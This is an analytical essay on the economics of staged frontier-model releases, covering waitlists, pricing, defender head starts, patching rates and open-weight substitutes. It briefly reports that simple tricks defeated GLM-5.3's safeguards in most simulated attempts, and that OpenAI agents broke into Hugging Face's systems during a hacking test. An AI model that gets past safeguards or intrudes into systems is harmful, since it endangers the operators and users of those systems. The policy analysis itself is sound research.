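More than a million people joined Bing's waitlist within 48 hours, according to Search Engine Land's *Over one million people signed up to try the new AI-powered Bing*. Joining was free, so the number mostly measured curiosity. Enthusiasts also tend to join first, so if a lab assumes everyone else will be as keen, it will rent too much capacity.

The number of sign-ups can also understate demand. One entry may be a student who will ask three questions or a company that will send a million requests a day. Businesses that need a firm starting date may not sign up. A list of names also doesn't show how badly people want the product. In a forum post called *Stuck on GPT-4 waitlist. How about bidding on requests or something?*, a developer who had waited over a month offered to pay about ten times the going price. This is one anecdote, but the developer got the same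 treatment in the queue as someone who was merely curious.

Usage figures are better evidence of demand than waitlist figures, but they need care if some of the use is free. When OpenAI dropped the DALL-E waitlist, it had more than 1.5 million active users, who made over 2 million images a day. Each request produced three or four images, so the average user made between 10 and 13 requests a month. After the first month, everyone got 15 free requests a month, so the average user had no need to pay. The totals are therefore weak evidence of how many people would buy extra requests at 13 cents each.

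Paid use at a fixed price shows the minimum number of people who think the product is worth that price. It does not show how many would pay double, which the laboratory can learn only by changing the price. Once capacity runs out, sales also stop tracking demand, and statisticians call such data censored. A laboratory that sells all of its million places knows that demand is at least a million, but not whether it is 1.1 million or 10 million.

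A waitlist is most informative about demand when people have to pay to join it. OpenAI now offers large customers something similar through its *Reserved Tier for API Customers*, which lets them buy computing capacity, measured in dollars per minute, in advance. One such contract predicts future demand more reliably than thousands of free sign-ups.

### When a queue is worth its lost sales

Suppose a laboratory has to rent computing capacity for the rest of the year before it knows how many customers it will have. Operations researchers call this a newsvendor problem, after the newspaper seller who must buy the day's copies before knowing how many will sell. Either 1 million or 4 million people will want the model, with equal probability. Each customer pays $20 a month, and capacity for one customer costs the laboratory $8 a month whether or not anyone uses it.

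The laboratory could also rent capacity for 1 million, put everyone else in a queue for three months, and rent more if the queue turns out to be long. In millions of dollars of profit over twelve months, the choices compare as follows:

| Plan | If 1 million want it | If 4 million want it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for 4 million now | −144 | 576 | 216 |
| Rent for 1 million all year | 144 | 144 | 144 |
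| Queue for three months, then decide | 144 | 468 | 306 |

The queue costs $108 million in lost profit if demand is high, but saves $288 million in idle capacity if demand is low. On average, it is worth $90 million more than renting for 4 million at once, and it would still be worthwhile if it lasted up to eight months.

This assumes that the waitlist reveals true demand. If 4 million people would sign up for free whether true demand is high or low, the laboratory would learn nothing by waiting three months. It would then rent capacity for 4 million people and make $198 million on average, $18 million less than if it had rented immediately. Asking people to pay for the first month in advance could therefore be worth over $100 million to this laboratory.

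Impatient customers also reduce the value of the queue. If more than about 56% of the people waiting gave up for good, the laboratory would do better without a queue. Tsai (2022), in *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist*, quotes a commenter who thought DALL-E had "missed the boat" while competing image generators appeared. Idle capacity may have other uses, such as training the next model. If the laboratory could recover half the cost of that capacity this way, the longest worthwhile queue would fall from eight months to four.

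Real demand can be even less certain than in this example. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but that its revenue and usage grew 80-fold on an annualised basis in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said this was the reason for the company's "difficulties with compute".

### The price of Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview had no public waitlist to count. AWS told customers in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) that Amazon would contact them if their organisation was on the list.

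Anthropic priced the model at $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text it reads) and $125 per million output tokens (the fragments it writes). But partners would pay these prices only after the research preview. Until then, the company's $100 million in usage credits would cover "substantial usage".

Credits make it harder to infer from usage what partners would pay. Suppose a bank wants to scan a program, and the model has to read 100 million tokens and write 10 million. The scan costs $3,750 at the list price. A bank that values it at only $500 will still run it if it has credits to spare, and Anthropic will see the same usage as from a bank that would gladly have paid in full. Usage is more informative if credits are scarce. Divided equally among about 50 partners, $100 million in credits would cover about 530 such scans each, so a partner with thousands of programs would have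 to choose the most important ones. The best evidence of willingness to pay would be how much partners bought after their credits ran out, which Anthropic can see but outsiders cannot.

The credits are also a poor measure of the option premium, because they are valued at a price Anthropic chose before any partner had paid it. In June, Anthropic launched Mythos 5 at $10 and $50, less than half that price, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). The tokens that $100 million had bought would cost $40 million at those prices, and $32 million at Anthropic's prices for Mythos 5.2, $8 and $40. The premium should be the cost of running the model for the partners or what Anthropic could have earned by using the same computers for something else, whichever is more.

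### Fable 5 and the moving deadline

Anthropic learned about demand more openly after it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict" (quoted in CMOtech Asia), and at first gave subscribers access only until 22 June. The export control directive interrupted this trial. When the model returned on 1 July, Anthropic let subscribers spend up to half their weekly usage limit on it for one more week, after which they would have to buy credits (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

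Anthropic then moved the deadline again, to 19 July. Willison (2026) explained that the company wanted to know more about demand and computing capacity before committing to keep the model cheap for subscribers. On 20 July, Anthropic made Fable 5 a permanent part of its more expensive plans and gave customers on the $20 plan a single $100 credit instead. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reported that general usage limits fell by a third on the same day, so subscribers who kept the model could use it a third less than before.

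Subscribers probably used Fable 5 more during the trial than they would in the long run. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, wrote that many people had been losing sleep to make the most of it before the deadline. He thought competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made the original plan untenable, more than anything Anthropic had learned about demand. Few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model if a rival's included one about as good.

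### Is scarcity just marketing?

The security expert Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he accused journalists of repeating the company's claims uncritically, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details. Other sceptics suspected that Anthropic restricted access because it was short of computers. Lee (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that this accusation was growing louder as Anthropic's service became less reliable, although the company said safety was its only motive.

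Anthropic's reply to the complaint about secrecy is reasonable, since publishing flaws before anyone has fixed them would help attackers. Anthropic also cited outside evidence for its claims about the model. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage cyberattacks.

The timing of the public release does not show whether safety or capacity was the real constraint, because both had changed by June. Anthropic had doubled its staff working on cyber safeguards in the month before the launch, but it had also turned to Elon Musk, a competitor, for more computing capacity. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Dianne Na Penn of Anthropic said the release was "very much due to" greater confidence in the safeguards. Fortune also noted that the company had confidentially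 filed to go public just over a week earlier, which would have made publicity and revenue especially welcome.

The restrictions that remained are better evidence. Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 share one underlying model, so a request should need about as much computing capacity under either name. Caution can therefore explain why Anthropic still checks who uses Mythos, while a shortage of capacity cannot. Capacity may still have played a part in April, and a restriction can be both prudent and good publicity. For the laboratory, publicity offsets part of the option premium, and it comes from announcing a preview, whether or not the laboratory learns anything from the preview.

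### Who benefits from knowing

A laboratory keeps most of the value of what it learns about demand. In the capacity example, the extra $90 million is its own profit. Google also learned from Microsoft's announcement of a million sign-ups that people wanted to try AI search, but competitors do not see who paid or how much each customer used. Much of the value of safety information, by contrast, goes to people outside the company.

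A laboratory therefore has good reason to run a waitlist that measures demand well, even if it measures safety risks poorly. It will want to admit likely buyers, record what they use, and end the waitlist once it knows how much capacity to rent, even if it has not yet learned how people misuse the model. Microsoft's May 2023 announcement about Bing fits this pattern. The company reported over half a billion chats, 200 million images and 100 million daily users, but gave no figures on harmful content, saying only that it had continued to add safeguards.

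People who sign up for a consumer product are more like the general public than vetted partners are. With little extra effort, a laboratory could admit them from a waitlist by lottery. The early users would then be a fair sample of the whole list, and those still waiting would form a comparison group. For example, a school that won access to an AI tutor could be compared with one that did not. Instead of using a lottery, Microsoft moved people up its waitlist for installing its app.

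## How much is a head start for defenders worth?

So far, the benefit of a limited phase has come from what the laboratory learns. A limited phase can also be useful even if the laboratory learns nothing, because software maintainers can use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers have it. The defender window is the period when selected defenders have a model and attackers don't.

### Information or preparation

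In the earlier worked example, wide release brings a benefit of 100 and a 0.2 probability of a harm of 400, and the limited phase costs 10. Suppose the phase reveals nothing, but its users repair enough software to reduce the possible harm to 300. Releasing the model afterwards is worth 100 − 0.2 × 300 − 10 = 30, against 20 for releasing it at once. The value of information is zero because the laboratory would have released the model anyway, but the phase is still worth its cost.

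If the phase also catches 60% of harmful models, as in the original example, staging is worth 54 instead of 46. The repairs add only 8, compared with 20 when the laboratory learned nothing, because they make no difference when the laboratory finds the harm and withholds the model. Adding the separate values of the two benefits would therefore overstate their combined value. The exception is when attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere, since repairs then help even if the laboratory never releases its own.

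Guerreiro and colleagues treat a limited phase as a test that reduces uncertainty about harm. Anthropic described Project Glasswing mainly as preparation, meant to give the most important defenders an "asymmetric advantage" before other companies had similar models. Which purpose a limited phase serves affects how long it should last and who should take part.

A test should end once further use is unlikely to change the decision. Even if that happens on the first day, defenders should have time for repairs until another week would prevent less harm than the delay causes.

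A test also needs users who resemble the eventual public, including careless ones, while repairs need people who maintain widely used software. Guerreiro and colleagues' formula gives a smaller group of testers when the model is more dangerous. But a more dangerous model also means there is more to fix, so repairs need more defenders, provided they are trustworthy. Anthropic expanded access from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months while it still considered the model too dangerous for the public, which makes more sense as preparation than as a test.

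Google also gave cybersecurity defenders previews of Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, but these lasted only 13 days. Anthropic says serious flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. Thirteen days may be long enough to discover that a filter is too strict, but it leaves defenders little time to repair anything.

### Deadlines for repairing software

People who find software flaws have long faced a similar problem. Publishing a flaw immediately lets attackers use it before anyone has an update that fixes it, but keeping it secret indefinitely gives the software's maker little reason to hurry. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) analysed the "protected period" that a coordinator gives the maker before publishing. This period should be long enough for the maker to write the update but short enough to discourage delay.

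The software industry's convention is to give developers about 90 days to fix a reported flaw before publishing it. Anthropic follows this convention for the flaws its models find, but publishes about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that comes sooner.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for this system to work. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the patch must arrive before someone else finds the flaw independently, and users must be able to install the patch before attackers use it to work out the flaw. AI weakens all three conditions because several people can now find the same flaw cheaply, and the time it takes to turn a published patch into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

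A defender window gives defenders exclusive use of a tool that finds many flaws, rather than secrecy about one. But it doesn't automatically pressure anyone to repair those flaws. A software maker with a 90-day deadline knows when the flaw will become public, whereas Glasswing's members did not know when Anthropic would release a comparable model. The usual deadlines still applied to flaws that Anthropic reported to others.

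An announced release date would give defenders a reason to hurry, and legal liability for leaving known flaws open might too. But a promised date also makes it harder for the laboratory to stop if it finds something alarming, as the OpenAI and Google previews showed. A laboratory that wants both information and repairs therefore has to compromise, for example by announcing the earliest date on which it might release the model without promising to release it then.

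### A race in weekly rounds

Landolt and colleagues calculate the best length for a defender window using a game with three players: a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. It works as follows:

1. The laboratory picks a window of between 0 and 48 weeks. The defender gets the new model immediately, and the attacker has to make do with the previous one until the window closes. The laboratory can also withhold the new model from both.
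2. Each week, the defender attempts one step on one flaw. The steps are to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it to users.
3. In the same week, the attacker also attempts one step, which may be finding a flaw, writing an exploit or using an exploit that is ready. Once the defender has shipped a patch, the attacker can also try to build an exploit by studying it.
4. Shipping a patch always succeeds, and so does using a finished exploit. The other steps succeed with a probability that depends on the player's model, and a player who fails can try again the next week.
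5. An attack does damage of 1 multiplied by the share of users who have not installed the patch. That share falls by 11 percentage points a week after the patch ships, so everyone is protected after about nine weeks.

Landolt and colleagues solve the game by working backwards from the last week, when neither side has to think about the future, to find each side's best choices. They repeat this for every possible window. The laboratory picks the window with the best result for the defender, after subtracting 0.05 for each week of delay.

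These are the weekly chances of success for the two most recent models in the study:

| Step | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw (either side) | 22% | 31% |
| Write an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Build an exploit from a patch | 17% | 29% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test a patch | 29% | 37% |

A step with a 31% chance of success takes 1/0.31 = 3.2 weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw gives the average time each side needs, leaving aside exploits built from patches:

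| Who has Mythos Preview | Exploit ready after | Patch shipped after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

The better model speeds up both sides but helps the attacker more, because the defender has more steps to complete and Mythos Preview's largest improvement is in writing exploits. If both have it, the attacker's average lead doubles from 1.5 to 3 weeks. If only the defender has it, the patch ships 1.5 weeks before the exploit is ready.

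### The best window in the game

When both sides move from GPT-4o, the oldest model in the study, to Mythos Preview, attacks rise from 0.27 to 0.34 per round, but the defender's total loss barely changes, falling from 13.79 to 13.22. Withholding the new model from everyone does not help either, because it leaves the defender with the slower model too.

The best window for the release of Mythos Preview, with two flaws to repair, is 24 weeks. It lowers the frequency of attacks by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27, and reduces the defender's loss by 3.48. If the attacker had to use Opus 4.6 throughout the game, the loss would fall by 3.75, so a 24-week window provides most of the available benefit. Subtracting the delay cost of 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 leaves a net gain of 2.28 over immediate public release.

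Landolt and colleagues also checked whether errors in the success rates would change the answer. For each of four past transitions between models, they drew 150 sets of rates at random around their estimates and solved the game again with each set. Early access for defenders was best in 80% to 95% of the draws.

| New model (previous model) | Draws in which early access was best | Median window | Reduction in attacks |
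|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (GPT-4o) | 87% | 25 weeks | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (o4-mini) | 85% | 19 weeks | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Opus 4.5) | 80% | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Opus 4.6) | 95% | 12 weeks | 23% |

These simulations had one flaw to repair, whereas the calculation that gave 24 weeks had two. With one flaw, the median best window for Mythos Preview is 12 weeks, and the middle 80% of draws fall between 9 and 15. Adding a second flaw thus doubles the best window. Landolt and colleagues never solved the game for more than three flaws, because the number of possible situations grows too fast. Glasswing's partners found thousands of flaws, but they also had thousands of engineers to work on them, while the game has one defender who can do one thing a week.

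The first row is also hard to accept as practical advice. It gives defenders a head start of almost six months with o4-mini, a small and much weaker model. The game favours early access for nearly every improved model because it assumes that the damage from an attack and the cost of delay are the same for every model. The game is therefore better evidence that a head start helps defenders than that any particular model is dangerous enough to justify one.

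### How far to trust the 168 days

The success rates in the game are estimates rather than measurements. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 produce them by playing five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, who all used the same benchmark results and model documentation. Five human experts with different experience might have disagreed much more. The random draws test how much the answer depends on disagreement among five versions of one model, so they probably understate the real uncertainty.

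Anthropic's experience allows a rough check of one estimate. The game's rates imply that a defender with Mythos Preview needs almost seven weeks from finding a flaw to shipping a patch. Anthropic's average for serious flaws was two weeks, but that presumably covers only flaws already patched, which would make repair look faster than it is.

The cost of delay is even less certain. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of costs on an invented pair of models and picked one from the range where the best window was neither zero nor the maximum. Their finding that an intermediate window is best for Mythos Preview therefore depends partly on this choice. A cost of 0.05 means that a week of delay is as bad as 5% of one week's damage from a single unpatched flaw. If the cost were above about 0.145, waiting 24 weeks would be worse than releasing immediately, although a shorter window could still help.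 For Mythos Preview, some window remained better than none across the costs they examined, so their case for early access is stronger than their case for any particular length.

The game is also zero-sum, so the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Such an attacker wants to cause as much damage as possible and pays nothing to do so. Real criminals usually want money and may find it easier to steal a password than to exploit a software flaw. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites Verizon's 2025 finding that attackers first got in through a software flaw in 20% of breaches. If a window prevented a fifth of those breaches, the total would fall by about 4%, or by less if the criminals switched to another method.

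Other simplifications favour the defender. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, and patches probably spread too fast. In the data that Landolt and colleagues use, software companies take an average of 63 days to deal with a known flaw. In the game, the last user is protected after 63 days, so the average user is protected in about half that time. If patches were installed more slowly, the defender would probably need a longer window.

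### Comparing 168 days with 63

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public 63 days after it launched Glasswing. By coincidence, the game also assumes that a patch takes 63 days to reach all its users. Under that assumption, a patch shipped on Glasswing's first day would have reached its last user just as Fable 5 came out, and any later patch would still have been spreading.

At the game's rates, if a defender with Mythos Preview works on a single flaw every week, there is a 52% chance that the patch has shipped after 63 days, and on average 18% of users have installed it. After 168 days, the figures are 99% and 96%.

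By that standard 63 days looks short, but the public did not get everything the defenders had, because Fable 5 passed sensitive cybersecurity requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Unless attackers got past the safeguards, their hacking tools improved only to the level of Opus 4.8. A window of 168 days from Glasswing's launch would have ended on 22 September, when Anthropic was still giving the less restricted Mythos models only to approved organisations.

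Anthropic's window was therefore 63 days long if the safeguards were worthless, and longer than 168 days if they were perfect and no other company had an equivalent model. Landolt and colleagues leave safeguards and competing laboratories for future work, so we can't use the game to narrow this range. If safeguards work well, a laboratory can sell a guarded version while defenders keep their advantage, so the window is much cheaper.

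### What defenders found and fixed

The best-documented results come from Mozilla. It repaired 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, compared with 22 in its earlier work with Opus 4.6, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. One of the flaws it describes was 20 years old.

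Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws across all its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 in most months of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

Mozilla credits part of the improvement over Opus 4.6 to better methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new model. These methods include a system that makes a model prove each suspected flaw with a working test. Mozilla built that system with models that were already public, and could plug in Mythos Preview when it arrived. Its engineers had also seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found.

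Other organisations gave less detail. Anthropic reported that Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release. The partners had found 10,000 or more serious flaws, but Anthropic did not say in its May update how many they had repaired.

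None of these figures measures how much harm the window prevented. That depends on how many of the repaired flaws attackers would otherwise have found and used, and how much damage they would have done. Mozilla does not usually build exploits to check whether a serious flaw is usable in practice, and says that an attacker normally needs to combine several flaws. Anthropic reports one financial loss that the model helped to prevent, a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million at a partner bank. But the criminal used a stolen email account and fake phone calls, so the case is little evidence of the value of repairing software first.

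### Most reported flaws remain open

The record is much worse for open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws its models have found in such software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for 22 May, six weeks into Glasswing.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
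|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

These flaws are separate from the ones the partners found in their own software, although the Cloud Security Alliance treated them as part of the same 10,000.

Schneier found the low number of patches in May suspicious. Anthropic gave three explanations: most of the 90-day deadlines had not yet passed, some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, and maintainers already had more reports than they could handle. The deadlines no longer explain the low number of patches for flaws reported by May. Even if all 629 patches made by November had gone to those 1,596 flaws, about 60% would still have been open more than five months later.

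The true share patched may be somewhat higher. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company later found that many of its reports were duplicates and stopped counting them. More than half of the November reports also went directly to maintainers without an outside check, so some may not describe real flaws. But a patch counts as soon as maintainers release it, even if few people have installed it.

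In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's figures almost five months after the launch. Anthropic's summary listed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger showed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude classed 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. Other people had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that others can find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports are waiting for review.

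### When repair is the bottleneck

These figures support an objection to defender windows. If defenders already know about more flaws than they can repair, a model that finds more will not make anyone much safer. Anthropic agrees that the limit is now people's capacity to check, report and patch flaws, and some maintainers have asked the company to slow down.

Pesoli and colleagues make the same argument in terms of cost. They divide the cost of repairing a flaw into the costs of finding a suspected flaw, checking it, preparing a fix, and getting the maintainers to review and ship it. Suppose a model produces 1,000 suspected flaws at $20 each, and checking each one takes two hours at $100 an hour. If 900 are real, and each of those needs another 20 hours at the same rate for the fix and its review, the total is $2.02 million, or about $2,244 per repaired flaw. Making the search free would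 save only $22 per repaired flaw, while halving the repair work would save $1,000.

Landolt and colleagues' game supports the same conclusion. When they varied the success rates one at a time, the rates for writing and testing patches most affected the defender's losses and the attacker's success.

Slow repair can make the window not worth having, even though it might seem to call for a longer one. Suppose the open flaws would cause harm of 50 after a public release, and each week of delay causes a loss of 1.5. Engineers repair the worst flaws first, so each week removes a fixed percentage of the remaining harm.

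| Harm removed each week | Best window | Value after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 0 |
| 5% | 10 weeks | 5 |
| 10% | 12 weeks | 18 |
| 20% | 9 weeks | 30 |

In this example, the speed of repair has little effect on the best length for the window, unless repair is so slow that the first week isn't worth its cost. But raising the speed from 5% to 20% makes the window about six times as valuable, while shortening it only slightly.

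Different defenders belong in different rows of this table. Mozilla had the staff to repair hundreds of flaws in a month. Each week between May and November, open-source maintainers patched about 23 of the flaws Anthropic had reported, while about 150 new reports arrived. At that rate of patching, they would need almost four years to clear the flaws already reported, and no laboratory is likely to hold back a model for that long. They may be repairing the most dangerous flaws first, in which case the risk from those already reported is falling faster than their number.

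A laboratory that wants to give defenders a valuable head start should therefore first admit organisations that can quickly repair their own widely used software. For volunteer projects, the laboratory may do more good by paying people to check reports and write patches than by adding weeks to the head start. Anthropic has made a start by supporting an Open Source Security Foundation project that helps maintainers handle incoming reports.

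Defenders can do some of this work with public models. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already public, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. The benefit of a defender window is only what defenders achieve beyond what public models allow, and it is smallest for those who have not yet fixed the flaws that public models can find.

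## What is waiting worth when others can obtain an equivalent model?

A builder with an option on one field loses little if somebody builds on the field next door, but a laboratory that withholds a dangerous model has to consider what others do. Attackers can use a substitute, meaning another model or route that gives them an equivalent capability. If a rival, a thief or a developer of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) supplies one, the harm that the laboratory withheld its model to prevent happens anyway.

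In the worked example, withholding a harmful model prevented the whole harm of 400. Suppose instead that attackers would do a share *u* of that harm with a substitute. The loss from withholding is then 400*u*, while the loss from releasing the model is still 300. The limited phase catches a harmful model with an overall probability of 0.12, so the information is worth 0.12 × (300 − 400*u*), or 36 − 48*u*.

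| Share of the harm that happens anyway | Value of the information | Staging, after its cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 46 |
| 25% | 24 | 34 |
| 50% | 12 | 22 |
| 75% | 0 | 10 |

Releasing at once is worth 20 in every row, so the limited phase stops being worthwhile when *u* reaches about 54%. At 75%, the laboratory gains nothing by withholding a model it knows to be harmful, because it would give up a benefit of 100 to prevent harm of 100. If honest users could switch to the substitute too, the value of the information would fall more slowly, and would equal 36 × (1 − *u*).

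### Who has to wait

Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get the capability. States and organised criminals can instead steal weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers (distillation), buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. Small companies and volunteer maintainers often can't do any of this, so a restriction aimed at sophisticated attackers may delay defenders for longer than it delays the attackers.

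In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. According to Commey, Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves.

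Commey's economic model assumes that anyone still waiting for a substitute has the same chance of getting one each week. If sophisticated attackers obtain substitutes at a rate of *s* a year, they wait 1/*s* years on average. The rates for separate routes, such as theft and distillation, are added together. His illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year of restriction, an attacker would have a 61% chance of having a substitute and a defender a 50% chance. Both would have had the model if it had been public all along, so publication adds more to the defender's chances.

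A third group, opportunistic attackers, will misuse a model if it is easy to get but won't go to much trouble to get one. They have almost no substitutes, so a public release gives them nearly the full benefit of the new capability. If sophisticated attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere, the case for withholding this one therefore depends largely on how much harm opportunistic attackers would do.

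### When publishing beats control

Suppose we discount future harm at a rate of *r* a year, so that later harm counts for less. Withholding the model permanently then avoids only the fraction

*r*/(*r* + *s*)

of the harm that sophisticated attackers would have done with it. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 and *s* at 0.95, this is 27%. The other 73% happens anyway. If all the harm in the worked example came from such attackers, the information from the limited phase would be worth only about 1.

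Publishing the weights gives up that 27%, but it also has other effects. Defenders and ordinary users gain, opportunists do more harm, and the laboratory can no longer recall the model. Let *g* be the net gain from these other effects, as a share of all the harm that sophisticated attackers could do. Publishing is then better than control if

*s* > *r*(1 − *g*)/*g*

This is Commey's threshold in simpler notation, from the version of his model in which harm is proportional to capability. If *g* is 20%, publishing is better when sophisticated attackers need less than about 9 months on average to find a substitute. If *g* is 40%, the threshold is 23 months. If opportunistic misuse makes *g* zero or negative, publishing is never better, however quickly attackers can find a substitute.

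The discount rate also matters a lot. A rate of 35% a year is high for a choice that affects all of society, although it may be reasonable if the model's danger fades as people repair their software. At a rate of 5%, withholding would avoid only 5% of the harm, because most of it would occur in the years after attackers had found a substitute.

### How long a lead lasts

Open-weight models are the easiest substitutes to track. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, because the gap grows every day until the next open release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was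 177 days behind.

*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. One possible reason is that developers prepare their models for tests they can see.

For a laboratory worried about hacking, the relevant gap between open-weight and frontier models is the one in hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute measured that gap at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, a finding that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates to October 2026.

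| Estimate | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how far general ability and hacking ability can diverge. The model, which came out in July, was 95 days behind in general ability by Raschka's measure. But Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% in a British and American hacking assessment, against an average of 76.2% for top US models. The tests included turning a known flaw into a working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A laboratory that had treated Kimi K3 as a full substitute would have stopped withholding its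 own model too early.

Three months later, Moonshot had released an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had removed hacking material from the model's training data, which lowered its score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 on 9 June, so an open-weight equivalent took 148 days to appear.

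Moonshot also had little time to reconsider releasing the weights. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company began selling access on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, 12 days later. With Kimi K3, it had released the weights 11 days after access began. These periods are about as short as the 13-day previews at OpenAI and Google, but they end with the release of the weights, which nobody can reverse.

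### Mythos Preview's substitute

Less than six months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the company's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) said that similarly capable models "have now arrived". Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could build complete software attacks without human help. Simple tricks defeated its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

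Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing a free competitor as dangerous, but others shared its assessment. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published its own study on 17 September, which found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open-weight model at hacking. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

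The American study came out 163 days after the launch of Project Glasswing, so a substitute had appeared before the end of the recommended 168-day window from Landolt and colleagues' game. Anthropic kept the less restricted Mythos models for approved users after that date, which still denied attackers something because Mythos 5 was stronger than Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview itself no longer offered much that attackers couldn't get elsewhere.

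Uren (2026) drew this conclusion in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. That now looks a few months premature, given Kimi K3's poor hacking results in July. A few months of delay can still be valuable if defenders use them well.

The dates of open-weight releases also give only a rough idea of *s*. Some people may get an equivalent model earlier, since a thief could have obtained Mythos Preview on the first day, and anyone who gets past the safeguards of other closed models can use those as substitutes. Others may have to wait longer because they can download an open-weight model but can't run it. Moonshot recommended at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. A state can easily afford these, and individuals who can't may still be able to rent access from somebody else.

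### Whether defenders finish first

Landolt and colleagues left competing laboratories out of their game. Commey includes them by asking how likely selected defenders are to put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the laboratory releases the model publicly. The probability is

*m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*t*))

where *t* is the length of the defender window in years and *m* is the rate at which defenders finish, so that they take 1/*m* years on average. The first part is the chance that defenders beat attackers if the laboratory never releases the model. The second part lowers this chance because the window closes after a time *t*.

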